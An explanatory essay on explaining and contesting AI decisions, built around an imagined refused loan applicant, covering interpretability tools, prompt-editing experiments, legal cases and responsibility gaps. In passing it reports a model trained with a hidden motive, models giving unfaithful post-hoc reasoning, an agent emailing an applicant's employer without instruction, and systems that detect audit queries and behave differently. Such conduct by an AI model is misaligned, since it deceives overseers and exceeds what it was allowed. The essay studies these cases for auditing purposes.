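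A common source of such features is sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For any word in a response, an investigator gets a short list of active features, each with a label. Language models usually write the labels, since there are far too many features for people to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* explains. The list is incomplete because, as EleutherAI points out, sparse autoencoders can't reconstruct the activations perfectly.

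Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer, in ordinary sentences, questions about another model's activations. *LatentQA* also describes this task. An investigator could select the part of the response where the model refuses Ana and ask the oracle what the model was representing there.

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question about them. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair is trained to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original, which pushes the text to carry more of the information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor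 using the descriptions identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

The descriptions sometimes include details that never appeared in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible for auditing a model, but it helps less in explaining a single decision, for which there are only a few descriptions to compare.

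### Editing the prompt and counting

Karvonen and colleagues went back to changing the input. Their system, CHIVE, does this for language models in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a strong language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
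3. Have the same model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. Each time, collect 30 new responses and use the fixed question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and drop the weak cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the range was 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. CHIVE identified the cause by trying other versions of the prompt.

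| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both parameters renamed, to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only max renamed | 17% |
| Only min renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |

The names max and min led the model to the wrong answer, mostly in combination. As with Ana's high debt and short history, changing either one was usually enough to change the outcome. The other rows rule out some rival explanations, for example that the surrounding program caused the error.

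A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for Claude, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Some other investigators completed one for less than a tenth of that. At these prices, a lender could afford to investigate individual complaints.

CHIVE can also catch unfaithful reasoning that nobody planted. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining in its chain of thought that the show "was a big hit". The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers choosing stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, the model gave a plausible reason for a choice that depended heavily on position.

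### Three tools, no gain

After measuring the effect of each edit, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help predict that effect. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some versions of the test, Claude could also consult one of the tools up to five times. They repeated the test with two other predictors. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated an edit that worked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

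| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for models that wrote out their reasoning, and after attempts to find better settings for the tools.

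The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit changed, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only 3. It could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals people set for their channels on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of a different tool, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers replaced it there. But "xqc" is also a well-known streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers. The predictor had answered correctly from the transcript alone, but with those descriptions it wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

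This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success in finding a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a strange motive leaves traces that stand out because nothing in the conversation accounts for them. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something in the prompt that anyone can read, and the difficulty is working out which part mattered. They did not test attribution graphs. They also did not let predictors alter the activations and observe the effect, because that would come close to running the experiment. The result is evidence against three tools used in one way, and better tools may do better.

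CHIVE identifies features of the prompt that change how often a behaviour occurs, but it doesn't explain how the names max and min led Gemma to the wrong range, or what in its training made them so influential. It covers only fairly common behaviours in five models whose parameters are public. The strongest of these models produced the fewest behaviours with a clear cause. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured rates but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong.

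Edits to text are also harder to interpret than edits to a table. In tests of CHIVE, an agent made the same changes again from short descriptions, and about one result in ten failed to reproduce. If Ana's lender deletes a sentence about her divorce, her letter also becomes shorter and perhaps less sympathetic. The lender should try several ways of removing the information before concluding that the divorce affected the decision.

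### From a rate to one refusal

Suppose the model refuses Ana's application in 26 of 30 runs as she sent it, and in 1 of 30 after the lender removes the mention of her divorce. Ana received only one refusal, and she wants to know whether mentioning the divorce caused it.

Let p be the rate of refusal with the divorce in the letter and q the rate without it. We can't observe what a particular run would have produced from the other letter. But at most a share q of runs could end in refusal without the divorce, so in at least p − q of them the refusal must depend on it. As a share of all refusals, that is at least

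(p − q) / p

which is 25/26, or 96%. The divorce therefore almost certainly made the difference for Ana. If the rates had been 50% and 40%, the same formula would give only 20%, and the true share could be anything from 20% to 100%. Thirty runs are also rather few, since a result of 1 in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The lender should run more before it relies on the answer.

Saving the random draws and reusing them can reproduce the original refusal, if the hardware behaves identically. But once the lender edits the letter, the probabilities change, and what the old draws produce depends on how the software converts draws into words. Two programs whose word probabilities match could therefore produce different answers about whether Ana would have got her loan.

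### Rerunning an agent

Agents often take a particular action only once. Suppose the lender uses an agent to process applications, and at its fortieth step the agent emails Ana's employer to ask about her income, though nobody told it to.

Rerunning the agent from the beginning would probably not help. If it has a 95% chance of repeating each of its earlier steps, only about 14% of reruns will reach the fortieth step in the same way. The lender should restore everything the agent had read and written just before the email, then sample the next action many times. Karvonen and colleagues prepared some of their prompts this way, by taking long simulated conversations, some with tools, and cutting each one off at every point where the model was about to respond. They ran CHIVE on the results without modification.

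A rerun of this kind holds the first 39 steps fixed and explains only the fortieth. The lender might find that the agent stops sending the email if a note it wrote at step 12, "income not verified", is missing. To learn why the agent wrote the note, the lender has to repeat the analysis at step 12. It may also want to see how the whole run would have gone without the note. The agent might then search for records it didn't request the first time, so a log of the original results won't be enough. The lender would need a working copy of its systems as they stood that day and stand-ins for anyone who answered the agent's messages. It also has to make sure that the reruns don't send more emails to Ana's employer.

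Rare actions are harder to explain. If the agent sends such an email once in a thousand runs from that point, there is a 97% chance that the email won't appear in thirty reruns. The lender could run thousands, or compute the probability of the recorded email directly if it has access to the model's token probabilities. Either way, it may find only that the agent occasionally does this. It can then look for changes that make the email more or less likely, but no rerun will show why it happened to Ana and not to the next applicant.

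To make any of this possible, the lender has to save the following for every run:

- The exact version of the model and its sampling settings. A name isn't enough, as Young's doubts about DeepSeek-R1 show.
- Everything the agent could read, including its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Without those descriptions, nobody could have traced "xqc" to a default setting.
- Every search result, document and reply, exactly as the agent received it and in order.
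- Everything the model wrote, including its chain of thought.
- A copy of the systems the agent worked on, or enough information to rebuild one.

The chain of thought belongs on the list even though it can be unfaithful, because it suggests which edits to try first. The reasoning may not be easy to read. Davies and Bearman describe a report on misaligned agents in which OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' reasoning.

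A lender that rents its model from a developer may be unable to save all this. Developers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, since competitors could train on it, and Davies and Bearman recommend showing it only to vetted outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. The lender also can't preserve a model that runs on someone else's computers. If the developer has withdrawn that version by the time Ana complains, the lender can still read the input the agent had when it wrote to her employer, but it can no longer find out whether the agent would have written without the note.

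## Do explanations help people challenge a decision?

A lender can explain Ana's refusal accurately without giving her any reason to think it was wrong. If her debt is high and her credit history is short, a letter naming both is accurate, but it only helps her plan what to do next. She needs evidence of a mistake to get the refusal overturned.

How much evidence Ana needs depends on whether she wants the decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires her to show a serious possibility of error to get a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would meet the overturn standard, and they hold the lender to its own principles. They call the lender's refusal "normatively contestable" if Ana would in fact have repaid, and "epistemically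 contestable" if her true features made repayment likely enough to pass the lender's threshold. They leave aside complaints that the threshold is unfair or that the model discriminates.

### Mistakes somewhere nearby

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described in 2018 how an explanation might expose a mistake. The explanation reveals a pattern in the model, and the recipient uses common sense to recognise it as absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues examine this idea for three explanation methods, each paired with a common rule of thumb. They assume that each rule is correct, which favours the applicant.

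Suppose the lender tells Ana that it would have approved her with a debt of €9,950 instead of €10,000. She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at €9,950. She could also be wrong that similar applicants should always get the same decision, because small differences sometimes matter. For example, a lender can properly refuse someone aged 17 and approve a nearly identical applicant aged 18.

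LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, gives her even less help in challenging the decision. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, when we would expect a larger loan to lower it. If the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for cases like hers must be wrong, but the decisions may all be right. The model might give her a 0.20 chance of repaying €5,000 and a 0.25 chance of repaying €6,000, when the true figures are the other way round. If the lender's threshold is 0.5, it should refuse both loans either way.

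The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives similar applicants the same decision. Suppose it finds that the lender refuses 95% of applicants like Ana who have high debt, and she believes that ten years in one job should be enough for a loan. If more than 5% of all the applicants like her have both high debt and ten years in one job, the lender must be wrongly refusing at least one of them. (If Ana had ten years in one job herself, her rule would already imply that her own refusal was wrong, and she wouldn't need the anchor.)

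Freiesleben and colleagues arrange what a person can show into four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What Ana can show | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the lender did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted approval | Wrong data, or conflict between equally good models |
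| "Somewhere contestability" | The lender decides wrongly about someone like her | A counterfactual or an anchor, with a correct rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model gives someone like her a wrong probability | LIME, with a correct rule of thumb |

Most models make some errors, so evidence at the bottom two levels would do little even to trigger a review. The proofs cover only these three methods and three rules of thumb, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to do no better.

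### Evidence about the decision itself

Wrong data is the clearest ground for reversing a decision. If Ana proves that the debt on file belongs to someone with the same name, and the model approves her corrected file, the lender should approve her. If it refused because the model might be wrong about the corrected file, it would be disputing the model it relies on for everybody else. To make this challenge, Ana needs a copy of her data and a way to run the model on the corrected version, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if access".

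An explanation can reveal wrong data by luck. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because outdated records make her debt look too high for her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers is already that low. But the bank might just as well tell her about some other feature. Showing her the whole file is easier and more reliable.

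Ana can also bring facts that the model didn't use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student flagged by a cheating-detection program might produce early drafts and the document's version history, and Ana might produce a signed contract for a better job. To support the use of such evidence, they prove that deciding with additional features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker estimates the probabilities perfectly both with and without them. In practice, the lender has no model of how employment contracts affect repayment, so Ana has to persuade a person. The theorem also concerns features that the lender checks for everyone, whereas applicants will mostly send documents that help them. A loan officer who didn't allow for this would approve too many people. The theorem is a good reason to let Ana submit the contract, but it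 doesn't show how much weight the loan officer should give it.

The remaining ground for a challenge is conflict between equally good models. Two of the lender's three models approved Ana, and the lender happened to deploy the one that refused her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing a model that is wrong about her is at least the share of models in the minority, here 1/3, because whichever decision is correct, every model that made the other one is wrong. Estimates of this minimum tend to be too low when they are based on few models. Even if all the possible models were evenly split over Ana, the minority in a sample of three could never be larger than 1/3.

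This seems a good reason to review a decision but a weaker reason to reverse it. The bound is also 1/3 when two of the three models refuse someone. It measures how much the decision depended on the choice of model, not which decision was right.

All this would cost lenders money, because they would have to train several models, answer queries and read what applicants send them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision could become meaningless, and that a decision-maker who can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

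### What an ordinary letter leaves out

A counterfactual can help a challenge most in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If an applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, he may need no other evidence. But Huang and Grote point out that employers and lenders are unlikely to send anyone this counterfactual, because they choose counterfactuals for recourse. Advice on what to change has to concern things people can change, such as their experience or debts, and this rules out most of the features that a decision-maker may not use, such as race and age.

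Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the explanation about race even if the extra year counts as the smaller change. An applicant may also need to test features in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Three forbidden features with one alternative value each give seven combinations to test, and ten features give 1,023.

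A counterfactual explanation can be true but not enough to challenge a decision. Several employers turned Kyle Behm down after he took a personality test. To challenge them, he would have needed to show that a better score would have got him an interview, that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score, and that the disorder didn't affect his work. The counterfactual would have established only the first. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last, but another applicant with the same score might not.

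A model can also be accurate in general and use only legitimate features, yet be wrong about an unusual person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual about his diet doesn't prove this, but it can help him see that his thalassaemia is relevant, provided he knows a fair amount about iron. Explanations may be most useful for pointing people towards evidence that the explanations themselves don't contain.

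### Loomis and iTutorGroup

Two American cases show how much a person's ability to challenge a decision depends on what they can check. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk assessment program that Rudin later criticised, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could see his scores, but the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it weighed his answers.

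In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, since it came from public records and his own answers. It also noted that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But the court required future reports to include written warnings about the program's limitations, and said judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

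Checking the inputs would have let Loomis find a clerical error, but not a fault in how COMPAS weighed them. The judge's statement was even harder to challenge. If the other reasons for the sentence were sufficient, the scores made no difference under the but-for test, just as Ben's credit history made none. But nobody could have the judge decide the case again without having seen the scores, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to doubt that judges know what influenced them.

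The other case began with a test that an applicant ran herself. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the complaint by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the company rejected a woman over 55 who applied in 2020, then offered her an interview when she submitted the same application with a more recent date of birth. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

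The applicant exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limits without an explanation, by changing her date of birth and comparing the system's two answers. This worked because people had programmed a simple rule. A learned system might respond to age only in combination with other features, or through substitutes such as the year someone graduated, so changing only the date of birth might not reveal the effect of age.

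### 168 disputes

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, asked whether this pattern holds more widely. Stewart searched American legal databases, which returned about 800 results, along with regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' case lists. The final collection has 168 disputes from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, credit and policing. In each dispute, an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision, and someone challenged that decision through formal channels.

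A case counted as full access if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to build an argument, and as partial access if they had outputs or could infer patterns. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
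| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 challenges succeeded with some access and 1 of 11 without it. The one success without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants after public and political pressure. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Of the cases with access, 34 of 36 succeeded where the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and 33 of 35 where it had given none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost.

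Stewart says the figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, defendants settle when damaging documents come out, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases. The overall success rate of 85% suggests that these disputes are unusual. Many of the challengers were government agencies, and the data leave out people who clear up an error with one phone call.

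The coding raises further doubts. Stewart did all of it alone, and when recoding 50 cases two weeks later, coded access the same way in 47. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they made a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. The access measure therefore partly reflects how well developed a claim was, and better-developed claims would be more likely to succeed anyway. Loomis arguably had partial access, since he knew his scores and his answers, but Stewart coded him as having none. At least three of the challenges that failed without access were brought by Uber or Lyft drivers and ended because of arbitration clauses, so evidence might not have changed the outcome.

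The totals don't quite agree either. The full list of cases contains 13 failures without access, not 10, and it includes three that Stewart elsewhere describes as failures despite access. Even 1 success in 14 without access would leave a large gap, but the groups were selected so differently that the gap is weak evidence of what would happen if Ana got access to her lender's model.

All six claims that failed with full access were against online platforms, as in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence can't help where the law rules out the claim. The conclusion is right, but these cases are weak support for it because courts dismissed them at the start, when judges assume the allegations are true and plaintiffs usually haven't seen any internal documents.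 In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on anti-terrorism law and didn't rule on Section 230.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

The woman who applied to iTutorGroup twice had to give a false date of birth to run her test. Ana could hardly do the same on a loan application. Both Stewart and Huang and Grote propose giving people a legitimate way to query the model, so they can choose which changes to test.

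Stewart's version is more detailed. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the version of the model that decided her case. She would see the resulting scores but not the model's internals. If a change that should be irrelevant reversed the decision, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, the organisation would have to justify the difference. If it had not kept the model, the presumption would be against it.

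In Stewart's worked example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, so she no longer has to guess whether her age counted against her. This doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, since the employer could still try to show that the difference is related to the job.

Organisations want to limit queries because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or learn things about the people in its training data. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs for a typical system. The limit also restricts honest applicants. Ana could test all seven possible alterations of her three facts. With forty yes-or-no facts, she could test each one separately but would have only ten of the 50 queries left for the 780 pairs. Stewart replies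 that people need only test their own suspicions, and that a standard set of 10 to 15 queries could cover race, sex, age and disability. That set might miss the model that accepts only white men, unless it included combinations of these characteristics.

Fifty queries would be far too few for a language model whose answers vary from run to run. CHIVE, which traces a model's behaviour to details of its prompt, collects 30 responses to each version of a prompt, so comparing two versions takes 60. Stewart sets a threshold of 15 percentile points, partly because harmless rewording seems to move scores by 2 to 5 points, though that 2-to-5-point range comes from informal testing. For models whose answers vary, the limit should apply to the number of changes a person can test, and the organisation should run each one as many times as necessary.

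Choosing good questions is also hard. Huang and Grote compare it to seeing a doctor about a headache. Patients know their own habits but not which ones matter, and a good doctor knows what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers, like those Vredenburgh proposed, could give similar help. After hearing about Behm's illness and his job reports, a case worker might have told him to ask about the personality test. Without such help, the right to query might mostly benefit people who are already well educated and well advised. Stewart would add default tests that run on request and reports in plain language.

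Both proposals need someone to check that the organisation answers honestly. A lender could recognise test queries and send them to a harmless model, as in the trick Slack and colleagues demonstrated. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. As for the workload, American consumers file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, which Stewart puts at 4% of the people with active credit. Neither paper includes a trial with real applicants, so it is unknown how often people would find a genuine error this way.

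### Do people spot errors, or appeal less?

Explanations can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, those who could see the formula were worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected information overload. Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Participants in both studies were using a model rather than being harmed by its decision, and someone who has just been refused a loan might look harder for a mistake.

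ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, in which 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a scale of one to seven, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Even these lower averages are above the middle of the scale, and real litigants face costs and deadlines that the participants didn't.

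The court benefits from this effect because it hears fewer appeals, but a litigant benefits only if the ruling was right. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If explanations lower the rate to 40% in both groups, they prevent nine hopeless appeals and one that should have succeeded. An explanation that helped people judge their own case would lower the rate among the 90 who were rightly ruled against and raise it among the other 10. The published results don't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones, so they can't show which of these happens.

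Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, according to ResponseSource. Courts should treat people with respect, but a respectful explanation can accompany a wrong decision as easily as a right one. In a small 2019 study, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A lender could therefore adopt explanations because they reduce complaints, and the drop in complaints would not show whether its decisions had improved.

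Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

Decision-makers could instead write explanations to help people appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that public agencies use AI to replace standard refusal letters with individual ones that tell people what evidence they would need to win. Such a letter would have told Yaojun to mention his blood disorder, or at least to send his iron levels. It would have to cover every reason that was enough on its own for the refusal, or people might collect evidence that couldn't win. The language models in Arunkumar V's study often left some of these reasons out. An agency could test its letters by sending them to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing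 how many wrongful refusals each group gets reversed.

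## Who is responsible when no one instructed the decision?

An appeal might get Ana her loan, but it would not settle who was at fault for refusing her. Nobody at the lender decided to turn her down, and nobody wrote the rule that the network applied. Nobody had asked the lender's agent to contact anyone when it emailed her employer.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. Matthias starts from ordinary machines, where responsibility goes to whoever had control. A machine's manual describes what to expect, and someone who operates the machine as described takes responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects. For example, if you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

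Matthias argues that learning machines leave nobody with enough control. In outline, his argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot bear the blame itself.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

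Matthias says little about the third premise, because he thinks the problem concerns the people involved. Robert Sparrow defended that premise in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, arguing that it makes no sense to punish a machine that can't suffer.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own parameters since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it improves. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

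His other two examples support the argument less well. In one, a Mars vehicle that has learned to judge terrain from its own earlier journeys falls into a hole. But Matthias accepts that if an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would be responsible and society would bear the loss. In the other, a program diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A patient who gets a false alarm is therefore harmed by a trade-off that the designers made deliberately and can be asked to defend.

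The second premise also fits some systems better than others. Ana's lender finished training its network before using it, so the lender could test it on thousands of past applicants. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during use too, but an agent built on one may write notes and read them later, so its behaviour can drift in ways that no test before release would show.

### Four gaps

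*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. Explaining the outcome helps with some of them more than others.

| Gap | What is missing | Would explaining the outcome close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | No, but it can show where to look for fault |
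| Moral accountability | People who can give one another reasons for what they did | Often, if the system's opacity is the cause |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | Partly |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | No |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car crash to which the driver, manufacturer, software suppliers and regulators all contributed, though each has a decent excuse. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and it arose in large organisations long before machine learning.

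Explanations help most with moral accountability. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program can't tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis, and a faithful explanation would give her an answer. Public agencies have the same difficulty, and they also buy systems from private contractors and combine data from many sources. Some American states used contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and when those systems failed, the contractors were unable or unwilling to say why. Better explanation methods won't help if contractors refuse to use them.

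An explanation of a decision may or may not identify someone who is culpable. If Ana was refused because somebody else's debt was on her file, whoever put it there may be at fault. If the cause was the random seed the lender happened to use in training, the explanation could be complete and still identify nobody who did anything wrong. Oimann and Tollon argue more generally in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that tracing every cause and effect inside a system is not enough to solve the problem.

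A gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. One of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's examples is a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on people's privacy is not her job. An explanation of a harmful outcome might teach her something, but it would come after the harm was done.

### Blame for letting it loose

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but he could have chosen not to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use drunkenness to illustrate indirect blame, which is blame for a harm that someone could not control at the time but could have prevented earlier. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine may deserve blame for the same reason.

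This reply shows that Matthias's first two premises need different kinds of knowledge. Matthias says in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this statistical prediction doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But a company that sells 10,000 such lifts knows that about 300 will do worse. It can't name the executive who will miss his meeting, just as the drunk driver can't name his victim. If responsibility requires knowledge of the particular harm, the first premise is too strict, because it would excuse the driver. If knowing the general risk is enough, the second premise is false for most companies that make learning machines. Matthias comes close to conceding this in another footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls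 this "a different point".

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because either a harm was a blameless accident or designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators deserve indirect blame for it. They worry instead about "control gaps", where a machine acts with less control than morality requires and so exposes people to unacceptable risks. In a 2024 paper, they argue that people have a duty to close these gaps, for instance through human control or safety engineering.

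Dividing harms so neatly raises two difficulties. First, if twenty people each make one slightly careless choice and somebody dies as a result, twenty mild reproaches may seem far too little blame for the death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a footnote that one could define responsibility gaps by degree, which would allow for such cases. Second, separating accidents from carelessness requires a standard of reasonable care. Engineers have standards for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people still disagree about whether anyone can set comparable ones for AI. This seems a good reason to develop the standards, but a weaker one for thinking that nobody can be responsible until they exist.

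Other philosophers suspect that, contrary to the second premise, somebody did have enough knowledge and control to be responsible, but outsiders can't find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes calling these cases "epistemic responsibility gaps", and uses "control misalignments" for another set of problems that were also called responsibility gaps. Good records and faithful explanations could close many epistemic gaps, but they wouldn't answer Matthias's argument. Everyone in his story knows who made the lift, and the manufacturer still has an excuse.

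### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the first premise. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him, and Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer from him. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything the duty required.

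Kiener's argument relies on John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. Someone who should have taken the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can no longer prevent the accident, so he should do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself and assuring the parents that he took care. Kiener presents this as the best account of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

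If an automated lorry hits someone, the engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users may all meet Kiener's conditions. He therefore sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and thinks the practical problem is dealing with so many responsible people. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that, for military robots, a person of high enough standing should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does.

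Kiener makes a good case that people can owe an answer without being at fault, but explicitly separates this responsibility from blame, so it isn't the kind that Matthias says is missing. Kiener also doesn't require the answer to be a detailed report. The driver could simply say that he tried his best and could not have prevented what happened. Ana could hear this from everyone who worked on the lender's network and still not know why it refused her.

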